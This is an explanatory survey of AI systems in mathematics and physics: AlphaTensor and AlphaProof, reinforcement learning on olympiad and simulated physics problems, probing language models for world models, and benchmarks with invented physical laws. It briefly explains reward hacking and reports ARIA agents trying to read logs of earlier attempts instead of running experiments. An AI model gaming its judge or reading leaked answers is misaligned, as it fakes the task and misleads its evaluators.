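AlphaZero needed a position, a set of possible moves and a rule for deciding who had won. DeepMind later found counterparts to all three in mathematics:

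| | AlphaZero | AlphaTensor | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The position in chess, shogi or Go | The part of a calculation that remains to be done | The statements that remain to be proved |
| Move | A legal move | One multiplication and where to use its result | One line of a formal proof |
| Win | Set by the rules of the game | Nothing remains, after as few multiplications as possible | Nothing remains to be proved |

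AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly, and methods that use fewer multiplications can be faster on large matrices. A smaller problem of the same kind shows how the game works. The product of two complex numbers is

$$(a+bi)(c+di)=(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)\,i$$

which seems to require four multiplications: $ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$. Three are enough:

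| Multiplication | Real part still to be made | Imaginary part still to be made |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $ac-bd$ | $ad+bc$ |
| $(a+b)(c+d)$, added to the imaginary part | $ac-bd$ | $-ac-bd$ |
| $ac$, added to the real part and subtracted from the imaginary part | $-bd$ | $-bd$ |
| $bd$, subtracted from both parts | 0 | 0 |

The first move doesn't appear to simplify the imaginary part, but it lets each later product be used twice. Finding such moves requires looking ahead, as tree search does. AlphaTensor played this game by combining AlphaZero's search with a network built from the attention layers used in transformers. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

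AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The program wins when it has no goals left to prove. To prove that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n\geq0$, it could make the move "use induction", which replaces this goal with two others: $0\times1$ is even, and if $n(n+1)$ is even, so is $(n+1)(n+2)$. Calculation settles the first. Rewriting $(n+1)(n+2)$ as $n(n+1)+2(n+1)$ settles the second, because both terms are even.

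In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model proposes proof steps and estimates how much work is left, and a tree search explores the promising steps. DeepMind had another model translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practice on. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human experts had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

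Tree search worked for proofs in Lean, although DeepSeek had little success with it in ordinary text. This is probably because Lean shows after every line whether the step is valid and exactly what remains to be proved, which gives the search a clearer position to continue from than a paragraph of ordinary reasoning does.

### Why a proof checker makes a good referee

A small core program in Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, which takes little compute. A proof with a wrong sign in line 2 fails, however convincing it sounds, even if the other 10,000 lines are correct. A training program can therefore reward the model for accepted proofs without a mathematician reading them.

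Two recent results show how far this kind of checking now extends, and that it is valuable whatever method found the proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Because the hypothesis had been a standard assumption, a check that did not rely on specialists' judgement was especially useful.

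Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant or that its assumptions about nature are true. For example, it can confirm that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits, but only astronomical observations can establish that gravity is such a force.

### Physics problems with an answer key

Many problems used to teach physics have known answers that a model's work can be checked against. In *P1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used such problems to train two language models by reinforcement learning. They collected 5,065 problems from physics olympiads (competitions for school pupils) and from textbooks for contestants. They removed proofs, drawings and anything else that a program couldn't mark. The reward was the share of a problem's answers that the model got right. Algebra software recognised equivalent formulas,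 so a model that wrote $\frac{1}{2}gt^2$ where the key had $gt^2/2$ still got credit.

The researchers also removed problems that a starting model either never solved in 88 attempts or solved more than 70% of the time. The training method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model can't learn from a problem when all attempts succeed or all fail.

On the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the larger model's score rose from 17.1 to 21.2 out of 29.4, above the gold-medal threshold of 19.7. The smaller model's score rose from 15.6 to 18.5. The team had tracked scores on this exam during training, so it was not a fully independent test. Across 13 recent competitions, the larger model's average rose less, from 33.5 to 35.9 out of 52.9, and its score fell slightly on two of them.

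It scored 227 out of 320 on the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, as marked by human examiners, while the best human contestant scored 199. *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported a score of 313 on the same exam for an agent that breaks a solution into small steps and reviews each one. Reinforcement learning is therefore only one source of improvement.

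P1 also improved outside physics. The smaller model beat its starting version on every test used of mathematics, general science and coding, and the larger model did so on most. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, trained a successor that can also read diagrams. On a set of olympiad problems in several sciences, its physics score rose from 57.8% to 65.5%. Its chemistry score rose more, from 61.9% to 71.3%, although it had trained only on physics. Its biology score rose from 26.3% to 30.0%, but there were only ten biology problems. The gain in chemistry suggests that training improved general skills, such as careful calculation over many steps, as well as knowledge of physics.

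### Problems generated by simulators

Olympiad problems are limited in number, but a simulator can produce as many as researchers want. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that randomly assembles pulleys, blocks, springs and other parts into working systems. A physics engine computes how each system moves, and the program turns the result into a question, such as how fast a certain block is moving after three seconds. A model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value.

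The team had to remove questions that a model could answer correctly with faulty reasoning. When a block slides on a movable wedge, for example, a model might treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. The program removed parts of each system or glued them together, ran the simulation again, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This eliminated about 15% of the questions. With the filter, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 5.7% to 13.2% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, but only to 7.1% without it.

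A model with 32 billion parameters saw about 6,400 simulated questions and no problems written by people during this training. It improved on every outside test:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| International Physics Olympiad, mechanics | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Indian engineering entrance exam, mechanics | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Mechanics problems from other olympiads | 41.4% | 44.5% |
| Mechanics problems from textbooks | 39.4% | 43.1% |
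| American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2025 | 10.8% | 12.5% |

Some of these gains are small. The gain of 5.4 percentage points on the first test, which had 77 questions, is about four more correct answers. But all five models in the study improved on that test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training also seems to help with situations outside the simulator's library. On a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, the larger model failed all eight attempts before training and succeeded in four of eight afterwards. That is only one problem, and the simulated training consisted mostly of mechanics.

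Imitation worked much less well. When Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained the larger model on 200,000 questions with solutions by stronger models, its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. They suspect that imitation pulled the model too far from what it had already learned. The model improved when it learned from the outcomes of its own attempts, which is the part of AlphaZero's method that reasoning models share.

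*PhysEvolve* (2026) comes closer to self-play. Its model proposes physical scenes for a simulator. The simulator runs each scene with and without some change, and the difference in outcome supplies the correct answer. The model generates its own training problems this way, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

### What the judge rewards

A model can reach the right answer using wrong physics, and rewarding only the answer then reinforces the mistake. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses a checker that also examines how the model sets up and derives its solution. Training with this checker raised a small model's score on unfamiliar olympiad problems to 15.2%, compared with 6.2% when training rewarded only final answers. The model did not have the checker during the test, so it had learned something it could apply without it.

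The same issue arises with computer code, which can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow and waves. When the reward required only that the program run, 58% of first attempts passed the test, compared with 71% when the reward also depended on numerical accuracy.

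AlphaZero's method therefore carries over where success can be checked quickly and reliably. The check must be quick because learning by trial and error takes so many attempts. Before P1's training began, selecting the problems took 88 attempts at each, or about 446,000 for the problems in the final collection. Software can easily mark that many, but if each check required a one-day experiment, a single laboratory would need more than 1,200 years.

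The judge's reliability matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the judge accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so five out of six rewards go to wrong answers. The model may even learn to produce mistakes that the judge misses, which researchers call reward hacking. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues used only rule-based marking during training, although a language model can recognise some correct answers that fixed rules reject.

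Software can reliably check work in physics when the equations are known and the question has a definite answer. Examples are a pendulum's period, the algebra in a derivation and a program's solution of a standard equation. Many working physicists spend much of their time on such calculations, so methods that rely on these checks are useful in research as well as in exams.

Candidates for an unknown law usually have to be tested by experiment, which can be slow and expensive. Scoring them against existing measurements is cheaper, and symbolic regression already does this, but many wrong formulas fit any finite set of measurements. A simulator cannot replace experiments here because its results depend on the laws built into it. For example, a simulator built on Newton's law of gravity would have scored the correct prediction for Mercury's orbit as wrong by 43 arcseconds per century.

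Choosing a question worth asking is even harder to reward, since the question's value may not be clear for years. The shortage of good ways to judge work in physics is probably one reason AI has made slower progress on open problems there than in mathematics.

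## What models trained on text know about physical quantities

Newton's formula appears many times in a language model's training text. Exam questions usually name the quantities involved, so they rarely show whether the model can connect the formula with raw measurements. Researchers have therefore given language models unlabeled lists of numbers to complete or continue, and have looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity.

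### An orbit with ten known forces

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their orbit experiment on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the data in the prompt. They told each model that it was a physics expert and that a planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, and they listed the planet's coordinates at 450 moments. For ten of those moments they also gave an "outcome", without telling the model that it was the strength of the gravitational force. The model could reason at any length before filling in the missing outcomes.

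In the published example, the outcome at $(-26.06,-7.01)$ is $2.908\times10^{-5}$. The squared distance from the sun is about 728.3, and their product is 0.0212. If the outcome is an inverse-square force, this product must be the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, $(-20.28,-15.66)$, the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be about $3.23\times10^{-5}$, or 11% more. Ten known values scattered along the path are enough to check this rule and reject, say, an inverse-cube force.

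Vafa and colleagues tried five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas in these predictions than in the orbit transformer's, but the researchers caution that this may be because they used fewer solar systems.

In the published example, linear interpolation between the known values would have come close to the true ones without using any physical law, so the poor predictions suggest more than a failure to recognise Newton's formula behind an unlabelled column. The models also had to write out 450 numbers without running code, whereas an agent could test the inverse-square rule in a few lines of code. All three models are more than a year behind the current ones, so the result is weak evidence about how today's systems would perform.

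### Continuing a series of numbers

Language models had earlier done much better at a different task, continuing a series of numbers. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2, mainly the version with 13 billion parameters. The prompt contained about a thousand successive values from a system, written as three-digit numbers separated by commas, with no instructions. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about the system came from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

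One of the systems was the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

$$x_{t+1}=3.9\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule $x_{t+1}=3.9\,x_t(1-x_t)$ gives 0.819, then 0.578, and never settles down. The team added a small random disturbance to $x_t at every step. The rule multiplies this disturbance by $3.9\,|1-2x_t|$, which is about 3.1 when $x_t=0.1$ and nearly zero when $x_t=0.5$, so a good forecast needs the right spread as well as the right average. After 979 values, LLaMA-2's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution in both average and spread.

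In most of the systems, the error fell as a power of the number of values in the prompt. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since a thousand three-digit values can form about $10^{3000}$ different series and the training text had only about $10^{12}$ tokens.

Liu et al. conclude that the model recovers the rules behind the data. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, offer a much simpler explanation. Their program takes the last few values of a series, finds the most similar earlier stretch, and copies what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, with 512 past values to work from, it beat six neural networks built for forecasting and used about a millionth of the computation that one of them, Chronos, needed. Chronos often copied in the same way.

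Copying also produces a power law. In a longer series, the nearest match to the current situation tends to be closer. If the system's states fill a space of dimension $d$, the distance to the nearest match among $L$ past values shrinks as

$$\text{distance}\propto L^{-1/d}$$

For $d=2$, four times as much data halves both the distance and the error of the next prediction. The chaotic systems followed this relation fairly closely.

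Transformers trained on text develop attention patterns that copy earlier text. If "Urbain Le Verrier" has appeared once, these patterns help the model follow a second "Urbain Le" with "Verrier". Zhang and Gilpin suggest that the same patterns could also work for numbers. They did not test LLaMA-2, and their theory does not yet cover strongly random systems. But a program that combined several near matches instead of copying one would also get the spread of the noisy logistic map roughly right.

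Good forecasts from a long prompt are therefore poor evidence that a language model has worked out a law. Given several complete orbits of a planet, a program that only copies would predict the next one almost perfectly without representing the force. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that copying cannot pass, such as inferring a parameter that the data do not show directly, or predicting a system in a regime absent from the prompt. Vafa's orbit test requires the first kind of inference, which may partly explain why the models did badly on it.

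### What text adds when the data are numbers

Knowing the law in advance should also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS* (Wagner, Feder and Abend, 2024) tests this with weights on a lever. Each weight turns the lever with a strength equal to its mass times its distance from the pivot, and the side with the greater total goes down. One quantity is hidden, so the learner must estimate a probability.

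Suppose a mass of 2 sits 3 units to the left of a lever's pivot, and another mass of 2 sits to the right at an unknown distance, which has a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1. The lever tips left whenever the unknown distance is below 3, which happens about 63% of the time. Someone who already knows the lever law only has to learn how the unknown distance varies, but anyone else has to learn the law too.

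The researchers fine-tuned language models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters on descriptions of such levers. The models learned the task but needed far more examples than standard statistical methods, including one that had the lever law built in. They needed most of the extra examples to learn the law rather than the hidden distance. Describing the physical setting in the prompt made little difference. If these models had learned the lever law from their training text, they did not apply it here.

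Larger models that saw examples only in the prompt also struggled. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities were off by 0.21 on average, GPT-4o's by 0.24 and GPT-3.5's by 0.42. The team then asked the models to write a program that prepared the data for a standard statistical method, a task that is routine for today's agents. GPT-4 Turbo's programs often failed, but in 22% of the trials they led to an average error below 0.1, which no model achieved by answering directly.

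Yet training on text did help with the levers in one way, because the task was much harder for models that started from random parameters. Heneka, Nieser and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models — the Future of Fundamental Physics?*, examined this benefit on data without words, using simulated maps of the radio signal that hydrogen emits at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. The Square Kilometre Array telescope will record this signal across more than half of the observable universe. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its input and output layers for words with small networks for numbers.

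In one task, the system had to infer six properties of the simulated universe from a map of hydrogen. The researchers trained only the small added networks and kept the language model's parameters at the values learned from text. This system needed little data and beat a specialised network with the same number of trainable parameters. In another task, generating new maps, they fine-tuned the language model too, and it outperformed specialised networks of similar size. Starting the same architecture from random parameters brought no benefit, so something learned from text was useful for the hydrogen maps. It was probably not information about cosmology, because the maps reached the model as numbers through the added networks and not as text.

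The preference for simple functions that Gruver found in language models could account for this. For example, most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because doubling is the simplest rule that fits. But these numbers are also the most regions a circle can be divided into by joining every pair of points on its edge, for one to five points, and with six points the maximum is 31. Both rules fit the first five numbers, so choosing between them requires a preference. Text is full of lists, tables and computer code in which the simpler continuation is usually right, so training a network to predict them should favour short rules.

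Physical laws are often short too, so the preference should help in physics. It would also explain why the language models' force predictions gave simpler formulas than the orbit transformer's did. But those formulas came from poor predictions, and, as in the circle example, a simple rule can fit all the available data and still fail on the next case. Heneka and her colleagues emphasise another possible benefit of training on language, that the network learns to relate elements that are far apart. Copying is a third possible explanation. Comparing trained parameters with random ones cannot distinguish between these explanations.

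### A map of the world inside a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places into Llama-2 and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the network's activity. Probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 on places they had not been fitted to. Probes for the year a historical figure died reached 0.84, but those for locations within New York City reached only 0.36.

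They also tested whether the model uses such information. In the smallest model, they set a single neuron that tracks dates to different values and asked for the decade of a famous song, film and book. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This supports their view that language models contain "basic ingredients of a world model", though they say a map and a timeline don't model how anything changes.

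A probe could reach a high R² even if the model contained no map. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model might only record which country a place is in. The probe, which is trained on true coordinates, could then learn each country's average position and predict it for every place in that country. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that this would be enough for an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the language models reached.

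Barenholtz also ran the probes on much simpler representations that don't involve processing a sentence. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words a given word tends to appear near. An entity vector does the same for a particular person or place with a Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
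|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's static word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Much of the signal is therefore available from which words appear together. Texts about Peru mention other places in Peru, its currency and its institutions, and these associations are enough to place a Peruvian town in roughly the right part of the world. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear probe could use to tell countries apart, the R² for coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. When a whole continent was left out of the probe's training, its predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the continent's average position, whichever representation it used.

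Llama-2 still does better than the entity vectors. Its typical error is less than a third of theirs, and it orders places within a country more accurately, although its correlation with true latitude there is only about 0.35. Barenholtz accepts that this might reflect an internal map, or just richer associations between words. His comparison does not address experiments that change a neuron and observe the output, which remain the better evidence. The same caution applies to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which looks for dates and places in the vectors a model outputs, without access to its internal layers.

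Latitudes and years of death are facts about particular places and people, and a text can state them directly. A more interesting question for physics is whether a model computes a quantity that appears nowhere in its input.

### Energy that is present but may not be used

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of energy in Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They simulated three masses joined in a line by two springs and gave the model the masses' past positions. At each future step, the model received the positions of two masses and had to predict the position of the third. Its predictions improved as the prompt grew from 32 to 512 past steps.

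Some of the network's internal activity rose and fell with the system's energy, although the prompt contained only positions. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers and increased with prompt length and model size. The evidence is better for kinetic and potential energy than for total energy, because the total never changes during a run. The analysis covered 20 successful runs, so it compared thousands of activity values with only 20 different total energies, and some will correlate by chance.

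To see whether the energy signal mattered, the team estimated how strongly each part of the model's activity influenced the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, the parts most closely related to energy tended to have more influence, while parts that tracked the third mass's position did not. In failed forecasts, neither group tended to have more influence, but in nearly all of these failures the model predicted an almost constant position.

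Changing a signal and observing the result is more direct than estimating its influence. Liao and Cao (2026) did this in *The Objective Decides*, though with networks trained on physical systems, not language models. One network predicted a pendulum's next angle and speed from the current ones. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. The researchers then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another state of the pendulum, leaving everything else unchanged. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have shifted in step with the new value, but the correlation was −0.01.

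The current angle and speed already determine the next ones, so the network doesn't need the energy to predict them. Liao and Cao also trained a new output on the same internal activity to give the height of the pendulum's swing, which does depend on energy. For this output, the same replacement produced a correlation of 0.97. They obtained similar results with electrical circuits, waves and a large pretrained network for fluids. Replacing one direction may leave other copies of the energy intact, so the method can underestimate how much a network uses the energy.

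Their test also predicted how accurate networks were on unfamiliar cases. Networks that used the relevant quantity more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.97. The probe's R² could not predict this, because every network encoded the quantity perfectly and scored 1.00. Until somebody makes the same replacement in a language model, Song and colleagues' result is best read as a sign that such a model represents energy and perhaps uses it.

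### Everyday physics from video and from text

Much physical knowledge is too obvious to write down, such as that a ball behind a sofa still exists. Psychologists test this knowledge in infants by showing them events that seem impossible. Babies tend to look longer at a toy that vanishes than at one that reappears from behind a screen.

Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the idea to a neural network that had learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. The network predicted the missing parts in its own internal description of a scene, without predicting every pixel. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured its prediction error. The error was usually larger for the impossible clips, in which objects vanished or changed shape. Even networks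 trained on a single week of video did better than chance.

Multimodal language models, which take in video but answer in text, scored close to chance, as did networks trained to predict pixels. Exposure to video is therefore not sufficient, and the form of the prediction matters. It is also unclear whether the language models lacked physical knowledge, since a model can learn from text that objects do not vanish and still miss the moment when one does because it extracts too little from the frames. The comparison used models from 2024. Newer models have better vision and reasoning, so the result does not establish a lasting limit on models trained mainly on text.

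### A field whose experts disagree

Physics literature contains settled laws, competing theories and abandoned ideas, and a reader has to tell them apart. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but most do so only at extremely low temperatures. Some copper compounds, called cuprates, superconduct at up to about −140 °C, and after nearly forty years physicists still disagree about why.

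*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) describes an evaluation of six AI systems. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, such as what evidence supports a particular theory of cuprates. They graded the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written them. The criteria included balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

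GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 and the search tool Perplexity had access to the open web. The other two systems, Google's NotebookLM and a program built for the study, answered from a library of 1,726 experimental papers and review articles. NotebookLM scored best overall, followed by the program built for the study. The systems with web access tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones.

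Selecting the sources helped, but the systems still had trouble following how a debate developed. They often failed to notice that later work had disproved a hypothesis, which the paper proposing it could not have reported. They also missed relevant papers that used different wording from the question, and systems that included figures often relied on the captions.

The ranking calls for some caution because the specialists who graded the answers had also chosen the 15 review articles from which the library grew. This may have helped the two leading systems match the graders' view of the field. Google researchers led the work and a Google product won, although the blind grading makes favouritism less likely. The systems date from December 2024, and newer models may have learned to follow such debates better. High scores on problems with one correct answer would not be evidence of this, because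 experts disagree about the answers in these debates.

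## Tests with invented laws and with historical training data

A language model that answers a question about gravity correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it. To keep a model from relying on memory, researchers mainly either change the laws of physics, so that the textbook answer is wrong, or train a model only on text written before a discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues tried a milder method, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. The discoveries remain in the training data, so a model may still recognise them despite the new wording.

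### Gravity with an inverse-cube law

Suppose that gravity fell with the cube of the distance instead of the square:

$$F=\frac{kMm}{r^3}$$

where $k$ is a new constant. A model that reasons about this world can keep a good deal of what it has learned. Force still equals mass times acceleration, and the planet's mass still cancels. The pull still points at the star, so the line from star to planet still sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and energy is still constant.

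The length of the year has to change. Setting $kMm/r^3$ equal to $mv^2/r$ gives a speed of $v=\sqrt{kM}/r$ on a circular orbit, and therefore a period of

$$T=\frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{kM}}$$

If $k$ keeps the Earth's year at its current length, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes 16 Earth years to complete an orbit instead of 8.

Other changes are easier to miss. The potential energy becomes $-kMm/(2r^2)$, which exactly cancels the kinetic energy of a planet on a circular orbit. Under Newton's law such a planet would need to move $\sqrt2$ times as fast to escape from its star, but here it is already at escape speed. If it starts at distance $r_0$ and moves sideways at speed $v_0$, its distance from the star obeys

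$$\frac{d^2r}{dt^2}=\frac{v_0^2r_0^2-kM}{r^3}$$

Because the numerator never changes, a planet that starts slightly too fast for a circular orbit moves outward forever, and one that starts 1% too slow falls into the star after about 1.13 times its original orbital period. Under Newton's law, the slow planet would move about 4% closer to the star and then swing back out.

An altered law of this kind exposes a model that reuses a familiar result that holds only for an inverse-square force. The model might get the period right and then multiply the orbital speed by $\sqrt2$ to find the escape speed. But laws that are false in our world also appear in print. Newton analysed inverse-cube forces in the *Principia*, so a good test has to use less familiar laws or disguise them well.

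### Three worlds described in everyday words

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten or twelve plain-language observations from an imaginary world. The models had to find rules that explained the observations, state those rules precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work for errors. Each stage ran in a fresh session, with only the model's final answers carried over from earlier stages. Zhang pre-registered the study, fixing the prompts and marking criteria before collecting any data.

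In the first world, force equals mass times velocity, $F=mv$. A block moves at full speed the instant somebody pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Heavy and light objects fall at the same constant speed, because weight is proportional to $m$ and so $m$ cancels out. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster, smoke rises because its natural place is up, and the heavens obey separate laws. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. The models were not allowed to use words such as "mass", "acceleration" or "Newton" in the first world, and similar bans applied in the others.

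| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F=mv$ | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

A single wrong prediction failed the whole attempt. In the $F=mv$ world, GPT-5.5 got all the physics right in all five attempts but failed three of them because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. Counting only the physics, the three models passed 9 of 15 attempts. Gemini had a more serious problem, because in four of its five attempts it interpreted the observations as following ordinary mechanics, $F=ma$, which they contradict.

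Aristotle's world tests something slightly different, because the models have read about his physics many times, nearly always as an example of a mistake. The models tended to bring in later ideas under other names, such as "heavier per equal volume" for density. One attempt failed because Claude predicted how a feather would fall in an evacuated chamber, when an Aristotelian should have replied that a vacuum cannot exist. None of Zhang's eight conditions for the correct rules mentions a vacuum, so this question seems to test knowledge of Aristotle as much as reasoning from the observations.

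In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common error was to assume that energy was the quantity losing 1% per second and derive the prediction from that. In one observation, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which fits a 1% loss of swing per second, since $10\times0.99^{100}\approx3.7$. The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing, so if energy lost 1% per second, the swing would lose only about 0.5% per second and would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

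That is a real slip back to standard physics, but Decay World's rule is also flawed. For small swings, the height a pendulum reaches is roughly proportional to the square of the swing's angle, so when the angle shrinks by 1%, the height shrinks by about 2%. Both can be measured, and geometry does not let them shrink at the same rate. A model that calculates one quantity from another is reasoning as a physicist would, so the rule may have caused some of the 23 errors.

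The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In each world, when a model reviewed an attempt that contained an error, it reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. The models could not make further observations of the world, which is how a physicist would usually find such mistakes.

### Worlds in which a model can experiment

Several benchmarks let an agent choose its own measurements. One of the largest, NewtonBench, contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), its designers alter well-known laws in ways that keep the units consistent. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) explains that each area has equations at three levels of difficulty, three versions of each law, and three settings. In the simplest setting, the hidden law stands alone. In the other two, it is part of a larger system,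 and the agent knows the system's other equations.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent also knows which variables matter. It can query the law's value for inputs it chooses, up to a limit. With a hidden inverse-cube law and no noise, this can be easy. An agent that asks for the force at distances 1 and 2 sees it fall to an eighth, which suggests an inverse cube, and a third query at distance 4 should return 1/64 of the first value. Symbolic regression could do the same. The task becomes harder when the force is only one part of a system and the agent has to work back to it through other equations.

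How researchers mark the answer also matters. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* uses a language model to judge whether the submitted formula matches the hidden one apart from its constants. It also reports a prediction error over 5,000 test inputs:

$$\text{RMSLE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log(\hat y_i+1)-\log(y_i+1)\right]^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat y_i$ the predicted one. Because of the added 1, this measure barely registers errors in small quantities. Predicting 2,000 instead of 1,000 contributes a difference of 0.69, but predicting 0.002 instead of 0.001 contributes only 0.001. A formula with the wrong exponent could look excellent at large distances, where the force is weak, so the comparison of formulas is the better guide to whether an agent has found the law.

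*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less help. The agent proposes several rounds of experiments in a simulated world of moving bodies and receives only the raw trajectories. It must then explain the physics in words and submit a program that implements the law. The strongest of eleven leading models passed half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure, something that influences the motion without appearing in the data. Astronomers have faced the same difficulty. Le Verrier located Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, but the same reasoning about Mercury led him to predict a planet, Vulcan, that did not exist.

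These tests at least make clear to the agent that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms with movable balls. Fourteen of its fifteen basic scenes each change one law, and the other has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing. Such a control can show whether a model reports strange laws where there are none, an error that a benchmark containing only altered worlds cannot detect.

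The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, has tested agents on more than physics. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a program in which one copy of a language model proposes hypotheses, another decides which to test, and a third carries out the experiment with simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot judge how far the rules depart from known science.

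GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In a world of cause-and-effect relationships, Gemini found them all and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. Albert's scores are generous because they come from the best of three attempts and carry no penalty for false rules. A system that submits three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that submits only the three true ones. Even so, Rowstron and Chadha report a large improvement over the six months before June 2026, and the models they tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

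In early runs, some agents tried to read logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments when they could access them, so ARIA had to isolate each run from the others. Keeping the known answer out of a test therefore requires removing it from the computer the agent uses as well as from the training data.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

The other approach keeps the real laws of physics but trains the model only on text from before a discovery. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of a *Nature* article, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) traces the current interest to a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested there training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of general intelligence in AI.

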